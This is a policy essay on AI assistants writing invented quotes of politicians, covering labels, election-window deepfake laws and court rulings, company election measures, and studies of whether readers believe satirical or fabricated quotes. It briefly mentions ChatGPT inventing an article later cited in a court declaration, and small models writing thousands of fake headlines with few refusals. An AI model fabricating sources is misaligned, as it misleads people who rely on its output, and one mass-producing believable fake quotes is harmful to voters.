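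The other common objection is that users can delete labels, and they can, in about a second. The hidden markers that companies put in AI-generated images have the same weakness. Bernard points out that OpenAI admits in its own guidance that a determined person can strip them. How much a label changes what readers believe is a separate question.

This is why supporters of the middle view shouldn't rely on labels for short quotes. Anyone can turn a believable parody post into a forgery by deleting the word "PARODY" from the top. The stairlift line is recognizable as a joke without a label, so a forger who wants a believable remark has to write a new one.

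A determined forger will do that anyway, or use a model that won't refuse. *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* (2025) reports that 14 small models wrote 28,000 fake headlines on a single desktop computer and rarely refused. One of them took about a tenth of a second per headline. The middle view does little to stop such people. It does more to guard against carelessness, as when someone shares a joke with friends, one of them passes on only the best line, and a few days later it reaches people who have never heard of the humour site.

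## The case for stricter rules near elections

An invented quote posted close to an election leaves less time for a correction to reach voters. Suppose someone posts "Pensioners have had it easy for too long" under Candidate A's photograph in a neighbourhood group in March, and the vote is in October. Candidate A denies saying it the next day, and a local reporter looks for a source and finds none. The group's members have about seven months to hear this before they vote. If the post goes up on the Friday before a Sunday vote, they have at most two days.

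That difference is the main argument for an election window. Supporters of a window can be as permissive as anyone about satire at other times. They think a believable invented quote is more dangerous the less time there is to correct it, and that an assistant's rules should reflect this.

### Two days to correct a quote

Correcting a false quote takes longer than posting one. The candidate first has to find out about it, which may take a day if people are sharing it in private groups. A journalist then has to establish that the candidate never said it, which is harder than checking a remark against a recording. The correction also has to reach the people who saw the quote, and they may not read that journalist's newspaper. Where people vote early or by post, some will have voted before any of this happens.

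Once officials have counted the votes, there is little anyone can do about an invented quote that misled voters. A court asked to order a new election would want to know how many votes the quote had changed, and nobody could work that out.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a ruling on California's deepfake law, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California mentions automated calls that voters received before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. A voice that sounded like President Biden's encouraged them not to go to the polls. The calls were audio and weren't meant as a joke, so they are better evidence for restricting deception near a vote than for restricting satire.

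The obvious objection is that a strict rule in the last weeks of a campaign would restrict political satire when it is most useful. More people are paying attention then, and a joke about a candidate's pension policy can still affect how they vote.

Brazil had a similar rule. Its 1997 elections law barred radio and television stations from using edited sound or images to ridicule candidates from 1 July of an election year. Comedians protested in Rio de Janeiro in 2010, and the Supreme Federal Court suspended the rule weeks before that year's vote. The court unanimously struck it down in 2018 in the case ADI 4451.

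The effect of stricter rules before an election depends on the rule already in place. An assistant that writes any invented quote on request would have to start refusing the pensions line. One that helps only when the joke is unmistakable already refuses that line year-round, so stricter rules could affect only its doubtful cases, such as the news parody without a label. An assistant that already refuses all invented quotes would not change. Nobody would need time before the vote to correct an obvious joke, such as the claim that stairlifts will only go down.

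A law can also restrict posts made in the days before a vote, but an assistant knows only when a quote is requested, not when it will be posted. A forger who wants fifty variants can collect them in March and post them in October. A satirist usually writes about this week's news and can't prepare in advance, so restricting the writing of invented quotes near elections would inconvenience satirists more reliably than forgers.

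### What the companies changed for elections

AI companies have taken several special measures for elections, and most concern voting information or pictures.

In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict the election questions its Gemini chatbot answered. A Google executive, Tulsee Doshi, later said the company was acting "out of an abundance of caution", according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. In early 2024 the free version of Gemini responded to questions about voting by suggesting a Google search. Google has since lifted much of the restriction. In June 2026 Bernard found that Gemini and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search, answered election questions, while the default search page still left out AI answers.

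The restriction covered election queries in general. A filter that works by topic could easily catch a mock speech by a candidate too, but only as a side effect, and it would treat the beach speech and the pensions line alike.

OpenAI and Anthropic both decided to refer voters to outside voting resources. In January 2024, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would direct users who asked certain procedural questions to CanIVote.org. In February, Anthropic said in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) that over the next few weeks it would introduce a pop-up linking American users of Claude to TurboVote, a non-partisan voting service.

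Proof News then asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude six voting questions. ChatGPT never mentioned CanIVote.org, even when asked "Where do I vote?", the example OpenAI had given. Claude never suggested TurboVote, which Anthropic blamed on "a couple of bugs". Proof News asked Meta AI and Gemini the same questions, and both did what their makers had promised.

Proof News's test had only six questions, and neither company had given a firm starting date, so it may have caught a late launch more than a lasting failure. Anthropic had the pop-up working by October, and its *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) lists similar links for Britain, France and the European Parliament elections. Still, lateness is a serious fault in an election measure, because a window that opens three weeks late due to a bug may miss most of the campaign.

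Anthropic also pointed out that Claude could not produce pictures or sound, which *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) described as "eliminating the risk of election related deepfakes". That is true of deepfakes, but it does not prevent invented quotes in text, such as the pensions line. Anthropic's December review added that chatbots talk to one user at a time, which lowers the risk of a false claim spreading, but a user can still copy the answer into a neighbourhood group. The review does suggest that the problem was small on Claude in 2024. Election-related activity rose to just over 1 per cent of use before the American vote, and Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year. The violations it found were mostly political campaigning, which its rules then banned.

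The measure most relevant to satire came two weeks before the 2026 midterms. According to a 20 October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), requests for images of election interference, or images that may discourage voting, now produce cartoonish illustrations instead of realistic ones. OpenAI wanted to reduce the risk that an imagined scene would be "mistaken for documentary evidence", while leaving "room for illustrations and social commentary".

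This is a sensible compromise. Users can still get a cartoon that mocks ballot-stuffing, but it would be little use to a forger. The stairlift rewrite of the pensions line was a similar compromise. But OpenAI's change covers only images, and only those on the two subjects it names. It doesn't appear to cover a realistic picture of Candidate A asleep at a desk.

None of these measures sets a special rule for written quotes near an election. The companies' bans on impersonation, deceptive campaigns and large-scale campaign messaging cover such quotes, but they apply all year.

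### Laws with a calendar

Legislators have been readier than companies to count days, though they too have worried mainly about video and sound.

Texas acted early, with a 2019 law that makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence the result. California's AB 2839, which the governor signed in September 2024, covers "audio or visual media". According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, the ban runs for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days after it. Minnesota's law applies for 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and again once absentee voting has begun.

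South Korea amended its Public Official Election Act in December 2023 to ban realistic AI-made sound, images and video in campaigning during the 90 days before an election. Campaigners may use such material earlier if they label it, but the 90-day ban covers labeled material too. Singapore's 2024 law applies from when the government issues the election writ until the polls close, which in 2025 meant 15 April to 3 May. It bans online election advertising that uses digital techniques to realistically show a candidate saying or doing something they didn't say or do.

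Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, makes detailed rules for each campaign. Its 2024 resolution requires labels on AI-made campaign material and bans deepfake audio and video used to help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown gives permission. For 2026 the court also banned new synthetic content showing candidates, from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it.

Hawaii had the longest window, about nine months. Its Act 191 applied from the first working day of February in every even-numbered year until the general election.

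| Law | Window | Media | Satire | Label | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | 120 days before, sometimes 60 after | Audio and visual | Exempt only if labelled | Notice of digital manipulation, in a set format | No |
| Texas, 2019 law | 30 days before | Video | No exemption | None | No |
| Minnesota, section 609.771 | 90 days before a nominating convention, and from the start of absentee voting | Video, sound, images and close equivalents | No exemption | None in the law | Probably not |
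| South Korea | 90 days before | Realistic AI sound, images and video | No exemption | Required earlier, no help within the window | No |
| Singapore | Writ to close of polls | Realistic digital depictions of candidates | No exemption, but unrealistic content falls outside | None that lifts the ban | Unlikely |
| Brazil, TSE rules | The campaign, with a blackout around voting day | Audio and video for deepfakes; any form for fabricated facts | No express exemption | Required on AI-made campaign material | Sometimes |
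| Hawaii, Act 191 | February to the general election | "Any information" | No exemption | Set formats for video, images and audio | Arguably |

Only the last two laws give much reason to worry about a written sentence. Besides banning deepfakes, the Brazilian court forbids fabricated campaign content in any form that spreads plainly untrue facts and could upset the balance of an election. An invented quote in which Candidate A admits taking a bribe might break that rule. The pensions line is harder to classify because it expresses an attitude. A humour site could also argue that its jokes aren't campaign material.

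Hawaii's law defined deceptive media broadly, whether by design or by accident. *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruling that ended the law, quotes the definition as "any information, including any video, image, or audio" that meets four conditions. It had to amount to an advertisement, which could be almost any communication supporting or opposing a candidate. It also had to show someone saying or doing something that never happened, be convincing enough to fool a reasonable viewer or listener, and be made with AI or other digital technology. An assistant's invented quote about pensions could meet all four, unless "viewer or listener" excludes readers. The legislature evidently wasn't thinking of text, since it specified label formats for video, images and audio but not for text.

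The fake post is text in a chat window, but a shared screenshot of it, with the handle and time stamp, is an image that looks like an authentic record, and California's definition arguably covers it. Under most of these laws, then, a user who types the pensions line into a message is in a safer position than one who makes it look like a real post.

### The European rule on labels

The European Union relies on a disclosure rule that applies whether or not an election is near. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake image, recording or video must disclose that it is artificial. The duty applies from 2 August 2026.

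Satire gets lighter treatment but no exemption. If a deepfake is part of an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, its maker need only disclose that the work contains artificial material, in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A line in the closing credits might be enough. This burdens comedians less than California's label does, but deadpan satirists can't tell from the word "evidently" how obvious the joke must be.

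Under a separate rule for text in the same article, people who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A satirical magazine with an editor therefore doesn't have to label a speech about moving the coast, both because it has the editor and because the speech isn't published to inform the public. The Act doesn't cover the brother's joke at all, because the duty excludes personal, non-professional use.

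But for invented quotes, the European label has the same weakness as Anthropic's phrase "disclosed as synthetic", because readers can't tell from it whether Candidate A said the words.

### Why American judges rejected the windows

Satirists and platforms have challenged several of the American laws, and in California and Hawaii they won outright.

The California case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI version of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it. Newsom signed AB 2839 that September, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). *The Babylon Bee* later joined him.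 Judge John Mendez blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and permanently in August 2025.

The *Bee* brought the Hawaii case with Dawn O'Brien, a local woman who posts about politics. O'Brien wanted to share AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs, including one that would read "Satire and parody require labels". A federal judge permanently blocked Act 191 on 30 January 2026, three days before that year's restrictions would have begun.

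Hawaii argued that the *Bee* had nothing to fear, because no reasonable viewer takes satire for fact. The *Bee* therefore had to show that people might believe its jokes, so it pointed out that readers had taken its headlines for real news and that fact-checkers had examined them. The judge accepted this, which helped the lawsuit but somewhat weakens the general claim that parody fools nobody.

Both courts used strict scrutiny, the test American judges apply to laws that restrict speech because of its subject. The government has to show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work. Both judges agreed that protecting elections is a compelling reason, and Mendez accepted research suggesting that political deepfakes can influence voters or keep them from voting. The states lost because they did not show that less restrictive measures would fail.

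The judges thought better measures were available. A state could answer false content with true content, teach people to recognise fakes, or enforce laws it already has. Hawaii, for instance, already bans false information about when and where to vote, or about a candidate's withdrawal. Mendez also suggested a law limited to such falsehoods, or one that only a candidate who had suffered actual harm could use.

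Courts struck down both laws even though each allowed satirical deepfakes that carried a disclaimer. Hawaii required the disclaimer's letters to be at least as large as the largest text in the image, and Kohls's lawyers argued that California's disclaimer would not fit on his videos. Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke", and the Hawaii ruling repeats the line. *The Onion* had made the same point in its brief supporting Anthony Novak, whose case the Supreme Court declined to hear.

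The judges also objected to who could sue. In California, anyone who received a deceptive video could sue even someone who had only reposted it. Mendez thought this let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar". Hawaii let candidates sue, along with groups representing voters who were likely to be deceived, and neither had to show that anyone had been deceived.

California's law covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that might undermine confidence in a result, but it covered fakes of candidates only if they might harm a candidate. An invented promise by a candidate to double the state pension would have been lawful if it won votes, though it might deceive more people than an invented insult. Hawaii's law also covered falsehoods that helped a candidate, but a judge doubted that any candidate would sue over one.

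Finally, both judges found the laws too vague. Hawaii banned content distributed in reckless disregard of the "risk" of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. Most political speech is meant to change how people vote, so a satirist could not know where the line was. The state's lawyer conceded that the law could apply even to a private message that only one person saw, so the user who sends a joke to a politically minded brother could have committed a petty misdemeanour.

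These rulings weaken the argument about late corrections less than they seem to. In both cases the state's expert warned that deepfakes stick in the memory and spread too fast for anyone to answer them. In Hawaii, the plaintiffs' expert replied that the same is true of written misinformation. That is a fair reason not to single out video, but it doesn't answer the worry about written quotes like the pensions line. The judge found that answering false content was a workable alternative, which is probably true over nine months but may not be over the last weekend before an election. A ban covering only the final three days would strengthen the state's case, though it would still restrict speech by subject and have to survive strict scrutiny.

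Mendez also cited evidence that crowd-sourced notes on social media and the chatbot Grok were already doing this work on a large scale. But chatbots often attribute quotes to the wrong person, which makes them an unreliable remedy for false quotes in particular.

### Where the cases stand in late 2026

The California litigation isn't over. In August 2025, Mendez also ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove deceptive posts about candidates (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). He ruled that it conflicted with Section 230 (The Washington Times, 2025). California appealed to the Ninth Circuit that September. In their account of the appeal, Kohls's lawyers describe arguments about AB 2655, and their list of filings ends in March 2026 with no decision.

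Minnesota's law remains in force, mostly for procedural reasons. Kohls also sued there, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. The trial judge found that the law didn't cover his videos because he had labelled them as parody, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). Franson could bring a challenge because she had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. But Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an emergency order, and the Eighth Circuit agreed with the trial judge in February 2026 that this was too long. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional.

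Jeff Hancock, one of the state's experts on the dangers of deepfakes, submitted a declaration citing an article that ChatGPT had made up. The judge excluded the declaration.

Musk's company X is separately challenging the Minnesota law. *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (internetcases, 2025) reports that the judge put X's constitutional claims on hold during Kohls's appeal but let X argue that Section 230 overrides the state law. In December 2025 the judge refused to rule for X at that early stage because X had not shown how the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. Kohls's appeal is now over, and the court is holding the Kohls case for possible coordination with X's.

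The most recent ruling concerns Montana's *SB 25* (2025), which restricts deepfakes of candidates in election material within 60 days of the start of voting. Dan Bartel, a former legislator, and a political committee sent mailers made with AI, and three people or groups complained. According to a press release from Bartel's lawyers, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), the state's election regulator concluded in August 2026 that the mailers were satire and announced that the complaints would fail. A federal judge then stopped Montana from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee for this election, Lutey reported in September in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026).

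Bartel won with less than seven weeks to go before the midterms. A satirist without lawyers might well have stopped sending mailers when the first complaint arrived. The reason for having stricter rules just before an election is that courts are too slow to correct a false quote within days, but they are also too slow to clear an honest satirist in that time.

In March 2025, senators from both parties proposed a national rule, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213). It would ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-made audio or visual media of federal candidates to influence an election, with an exception for satire and parody. It had not become law when OpenAI endorsed it in 2026. Even if it passes, it won't cover the bare sentence about pensions, which is neither audio nor visual.

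### Somebody is always voting

A law that sets stricter rules near elections applies in one place, but Claude and ChatGPT answer people in most of the world. If about 50 countries hold a national vote each year and each vote opens a 90-day window, around 12 windows are open on an average day. With regional and local elections included, at least one is open every day. If a company applied its election-period rule everywhere whenever anyone was voting, the rule would always be in force.

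A rule could instead tie the stricter period to the politician, so that the assistant becomes stricter about Candidate A shortly before an election in which Candidate A is running. This is much fairer to satirists, because an election in Manila wouldn't restrict someone in Vienna who is writing about Austrian politicians. But the assistant would need to know that Candidate A is running and when the election is.

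AI models often lack the information to identify when an election is near. When France called early elections in the summer of 2024, Claude could not give accurate information about the new timing because its training data ended in April. Anthropic responded by telling users more clearly when the model's knowledge ended. Voters can then see that they should check the date, but the model still isn't informed that a period of stricter rules has begun.

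Searching the web helps a model find out whether an election is near. When Anthropic asked its models more than 600 questions about the 2026 midterms, Opus 4.7 searched 92 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95 per cent. But those questions, such as who was running, plainly called for current information. A model has much less reason to look up the electoral calendar when asked for a limerick about Candidate A's umbrella.

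The company could keep the election calendar itself and send it to the model in the system prompt. That would work in its own apps, but developers using the API would have to supply the dates. Companies would also have to decide which elections to include and how long each window lasts (Texas chose 30 days and Hawaii nine months). They have started with large elections. Anthropic announced voting banners for the United States and Brazil in 2026, and OpenAI chose the same two countries for live results. A council by-election in a small country would be among the last included, although voters are least able to recognise invented quotes when they come from candidates in elections like that.

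Invented quotes that could mislead people about who is running or when to vote deserve a strict rule year-round. A believable quote in which Candidate A withdraws from the race, or tells supporters that voting has moved to Wednesday, could cause people to miss or waste their votes. An assistant can use an impossible date, such as October 32, and lose very little of the joke, even though the old joke about the other party voting on Wednesday is mostly harmless among friends.

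For other quotes, a company that checks all year whether strangers could believe a quote is real doesn't need to track where elections are being held. The only drawback is that it can't be more lenient about the pensions quote when no election is near.

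## Do readers take satirical quotes for real ones?

A rule against believable invented quotes is only worth having if people believe some of them. Researchers have fairly often tested whether people believe satirical stories, headlines and videos, but they have done so much less for standalone quotes like the one about pensions.

People who argue about fake quotes often conflate three effects. A reader who sees a fake quote from Candidate A saying that pensioners have had it easy might believe it, think worse of the candidate, or vote differently. None of these guarantees the others. A reader can think worse of Candidate A without believing the quote, and someone who already despises the candidate can believe it and still vote as planned.

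### Belief in The Onion and The Babylon Bee

In 2019, Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, ran a six-month survey of more than 800 Americans. Every two weeks, they picked ten widely shared false political stories and asked participants whether the claims in them were true. Satirical sites were the source of 48 of the 120 false claims, though the researchers hadn't set out to study satire.

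Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real* gives the researchers' early results, counting only people who called a claim "definitely true". The conservative-leaning *Babylon Bee* supplied 23 of the claims, and for eight of these, at least 15 per cent of Republicans were certain the claim was true. *The Onion* supplied nine, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe those. Almost one Democrat in eight was certain that Kellyanne Conway, a White House adviser, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

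One of the most widely believed claims came from a series of remarks about Israel that the *Bee* had invented for Ilhan Omar, a Democratic member of Congress. *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023), the fuller analysis of the same surveys, found that 20 per cent of Republicans and 7 per cent of Democrats were wrongly certain that Omar had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act.

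That fake was unusually successful. This analysis covered the 480 people who identified with one of the two main parties and had answered all the relevant questions. On average, 7 per cent of them called a satirical claim definitely true, compared with 9 per cent for falsehoods from other sources. The figure for individual satirical claims ranged from under 3 per cent to about 16 per cent.

Even the 7 per cent overstates sincere belief, because some survey respondents will call any damaging claim about the other party true. In a separate study, the researchers invented falsehoods that had never circulated, and about 4 per cent of people still called them definitely true. Subtracting one figure from the other would be crude, but the typical satirical claim seems to have completely convinced only a few people in a hundred.

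On the other hand, "definitely true" is a strict test. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), satirical claims averaged 2.35 and other falsehoods 2.41. Both averages are close to the middle, which suggests that many people were unsure, and an unsure voter may still repeat a quote.

The main limitation of these surveys is that participants didn't read any satire. The researchers turned each story into a plain statement, without the joke, the picture or the name of the site. *The Babylon Bee* had joked that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, another Democratic member of Congress, claimed not to speak English when confronted with details of her climate plan. Participants read a serious sentence reporting that she had claimed this to avoid questions. The figures therefore don't measure how many of the *Bee*'s own readers miss the joke, and the researchers acknowledge that their plainer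 wording may have made the claims more believable. The figures are more useful for understanding what happens when satirical quotes are shared out of context, because someone who sees one in a neighbourhood group also sees the claim without the joke.

The surveys also can't show where people got their beliefs. Someone who was certain about Omar might have misread the *Bee*, heard the claim from a relative, or guessed. Poulsen and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe a story's claims if it had more likes, comments and shares on Facebook, and that this link was stronger for satire. At around 50,000 of these reactions, people no longer tended to disbelieve satirical claims. Popularity may make satire more believable, or people may prefer to share satire they can believe.

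Party made less difference than the Omar figures suggest. Republicans believed more falsehoods than Democrats overall, but the gap was smaller for satirical claims. People in both parties were fairly good at rejecting satirical claims that favoured their own side, perhaps because they found those jokes funnier and recognised them as jokes. The Omar quote is an obvious exception. The comparison between parties also depends on which jokes are circulating, and these surveys included more than twice as many claims from the *Bee* as from *The Onion*.

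*Reverse-Engineering Satire* (2019) gives a better idea of what happens when people see the joke itself. Players of an online game rated how likely real and satirical headlines were to be serious. They consistently took 8 per cent of the satirical headlines for serious ones, including "Baltimore looking for safer city to host Super Bowl parade". They also took 10 per cent of the serious headlines for satire.

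These are shares of headlines, not of people, so a small minority of jokes misled most of the players who rated them. That is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to judge the text of a joke. If deception comes mainly from certain jokes, an assistant can rewrite them, which wouldn't help much if it came mainly from a few gullible readers who believed everything.

### What a label tells the reader

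Garrett and Poulsen also ran an experiment comparing three ways of flagging false posts on social media: warnings from fact-checkers, warnings from other users, and a notice that the story came from a satirical site. According to Ohio State News, the satire label was "uniquely effective". People were less likely to believe or share a story labelled as satire, and they rated its source as less credible. Participants also valued the label. The article doesn't give the size of these effects.

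Poulsen and colleagues suggest this is because corrections work better when they address the cause of the mistake. To accept a fact-checker's warning, readers have to trust the fact-checker over the person who shared the story. The word "satire" explains why somebody would write something false, and readers can accept it without taking anyone's side.

Other labels identify AI as the author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested these in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, where 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Of those told that AI wrote it, 94.6 per cent believed the label. The arguments raised support for the policies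 by almost ten points out of 100, and the AI label made no significant difference to that increase, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they would share it.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, did find that an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made readers think it less accurate, though the wider effects were limited. Their sample of 3,861 people was nationally representative. The two results may differ because readers can judge an argument for themselves but have to trust a report. A quote is much more like a report than an argument.

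But neither team tested quotes, and an AI label on the pensions line wouldn't tell readers whether Candidate A had said it.

A warning that the words themselves are fake should be much stronger. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested one in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Their video showed a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the first experiment, 75 people saw a warning that the video was a deepfake before watching it. Another 100 watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

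Fifty-three per cent of the people who had seen the warning still thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 12 per cent of the group that couldn't hear the confession. Even among the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake, 54 per cent relied on it.

The warning did help. In a second experiment with 275 people, 86.5 per cent of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of it, compared with 47 per cent of those who got a specific warning. The researchers got a similar result in an experiment with 223 people, using a deepfake of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes a related experiment, in which a deepfake witness accused somebody of a crime. Also discrediting the witness did not make the warning about the video more effective.

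I am cautious about applying this to Candidate A. Carter doesn't exist, so participants knew nothing about him except what was in the video, and some may have treated the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out. Voters know other things about a real politician and can look for more. The videos were also serious and carried a warning that they were fake, and a reader who gets a joke may respond quite differently.

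### Written quotes compared with recordings

Most election laws on deepfakes cover video and sound but not plain text. That makes sense if recordings deceive people more than text does. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*.

In the autumn of 2020, researchers showed a nationally representative sample of Americans a feed of real news about that year's Democratic presidential primary. Some people's feeds also included an invented scandal in which Senator Elizabeth Warren said something damaging. The researchers hired a professional Warren impersonator and presented the scandal as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text headline or a comedy skit in which viewers could see that the performer was an impersonator.

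Nieman Lab reported the figures from an early version of the paper. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* gives the figures from the version accepted by a journal, which covers 5,724 people.

| Form of the fake scandal | Deceived, early version (Nieman Lab) | Deceived, journal version (Washington University) |
|---|---|---|
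| Deepfake video | 47% | 42% |
| Audio clip | 48% | 44% |
| Text headline | 43% | 42% |
| Comedy skit | 30% | – |

The differences between video, audio and text weren't statistically significant in either version, so the written scandal deceived people about as well as the deepfake did. This weakens the case for an assistant being less careful because it only writes text. The skit deceived fewer people, but 30 per cent is still a lot for something that was visibly an impersonation. Some of those viewers may have thought the skit was re-enacting a real event, and others probably weren't paying much attention.

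These percentages are much higher than the 7 per cent who were certain the average satirical claim was true. One reason is that the Warren figures include anyone who thought the scandal more likely real than not. Another is that the team studied real hot-mic scandals and wrote lines that would sound plausible in Warren's voice. Their fake lines were therefore closer to the bare sentence about pensions than to the speech about moving the coast.

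In a second experiment, the same people tried to pick out deepfakes from a set of news videos, and they found a plausible fake much harder to spot than an implausible one. Only 21 per cent identified a fake in which Hillary Clinton makes an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 per cent spotted one in which Donald Trump announces his resignation shortly before the election. This is good evidence that an assistant should make its invented quotes absurd, although the fakes were videos and not meant to be funny.

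People misjudge text even more often when they are looking for fakes. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) gave 501 people 32 short speeches by Trump and Joe Biden and told them that half were fabricated. They judged 57 per cent correctly from a transcript, 81 per cent from audio, and about 85 per cent from video with sound. Another 41,313 people who found the test online judged only 43 per cent correctly from transcripts, which is worse than chance.

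The two results are compatible. Someone looking for fakes can listen for an odd voice or watch the lips, while someone scrolling through a feed mostly doesn't check, so a fake video has less of a disadvantage there. The disadvantage is also shrinking. When Groh and colleagues replaced the voice actors with synthetic speech in a later experiment, people recognised only 72 per cent of the fake videos.

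Even an amateur can make a deepfake that misleads people. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, by Murphy, Ching and colleagues, describes how a first-year undergraduate quickly made political deepfakes with free or easily available online tools. In a test with 443 people, the videos produced memories of events that hadn't happened. But they may have been no more effective than plain text, according to the full title of PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*.

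### Fake answers written by ChatGPT

In all these studies, people wrote or chose the fake lines, but Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write them in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*. They asked it to answer questions from 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, as the panellists, half of whom were politicians. 948 people, chosen as a cross-section of British society, rated the real and invented answers.

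Participants found the invented answers more authentic than the real ones. The difference was moderate when they saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both side by side. They gave lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had deliberately attributed to the wrong person, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

Participants also judged about half of the invented answers to differ in content from the panellists' real ones, and this didn't make them seem less authentic. A user can evidently get a model to make Candidate A sound convincing while expressing a view Candidate A doesn't hold, and models have improved a great deal since the study.

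The real answers were transcripts of people thinking aloud on television, which probably explains part of the result. The politicians said "I think" far more often than ChatGPT did and stuck less closely to the question. ChatGPT may have sounded more like people's idea of a politician than the politicians did. However, Herbold and colleagues tested fairly serious debate answers. They didn't ask for jokes or measure whether anyone's opinion of the speaker changed.

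### What happens when the frame is lost

In a well-known BuzzFeed deepfake, Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump before the video reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice. Researchers showed the whole video to some people in a representative sample of 2,005, and showed others edited versions without the reveal. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here* reports that people who saw the edited versions were no more likely to believe that Obama had insulted Trump, but were much more likely to be unsure.

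The clip does less harm to Obama if viewers are unsure whether it is real than if they believe it. But that uncertainty may do more harm to everyone else, because it gives viewers a reason to doubt the next outrageous clip, which might be genuine. The insult was very out of character for Obama, so a more plausible remark might have convinced more people once the reveal was removed.

The best-known political example is the 2024 Kamala Harris parody that led to the lawsuit over California's deepfake law. Elon Musk shared it without its maker's parody label. The words were still a strong clue that it was satire, because candidates don't usually insult themselves in their own ads. Someone who heard only a few seconds of the cloned voice might have missed that clue, but it is unclear how many viewers thought they were hearing Harris.

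Readers can mistake satire for real news even when it comes from a famous source. As an example of satire fooling people, Poulsen and colleagues cite President Trump's October 2020 retweet of a *Babylon Bee* story about Biden and Twitter. The *Bee*'s name was on the story, and Trump had a large staff who could have checked it.

Written fakes were common around the 2026 midterms, held on 3 November. A week before the vote, people were sharing a post in which Trump appeared to declare victory and call counting the ballots a waste of time. Lead Stories debunked it on 27 October in *Trump Did NOT Post To Truth Social Already Declaring Victory* (2026). Two days later, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact addressed a very similar claim in *Donald Trump did not post on Truth Social about the Republicans* (2026).

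Engelbrecht (2026) reported on election day, in *Falsk citat deles af republikansk kandidat i Michigans tætte senatsvalg* for the Danish fact-checker TjekDet, that the Republican candidate in Michigan's close Senate race was sharing a false quote. A correction published in Danish that day is unlikely to have reached many people in Michigan, though others may have corrected the quote sooner.

More fake posts appeared after the results. A viral screenshot showed Trump telling voters they were enemies of "the greatest president to ever live". Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post 'Enemy Of The Greatest President' Message* (2026) found no such words on Trump's account or in an archive of his posts. Lead Stories' *FAKE Post Attributed To JD Vance* (2026) covers a post in which the vice president supposedly said he was looking for legal ways to avoid swearing Abdul El-Sayed into office.

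It isn't clear that any of these began as satire, or that anyone used AI to write them, so they don't show how often people mistake satire for real quotes. They do show that fake posts bearing a politician's name and handle are a common way for written quotes to mislead people. These posts are believable but easy to check, because a politician's real account is public and searchable. A fact-checker has no obvious place to look for a sentence that Candidate A supposedly said at a dinner.

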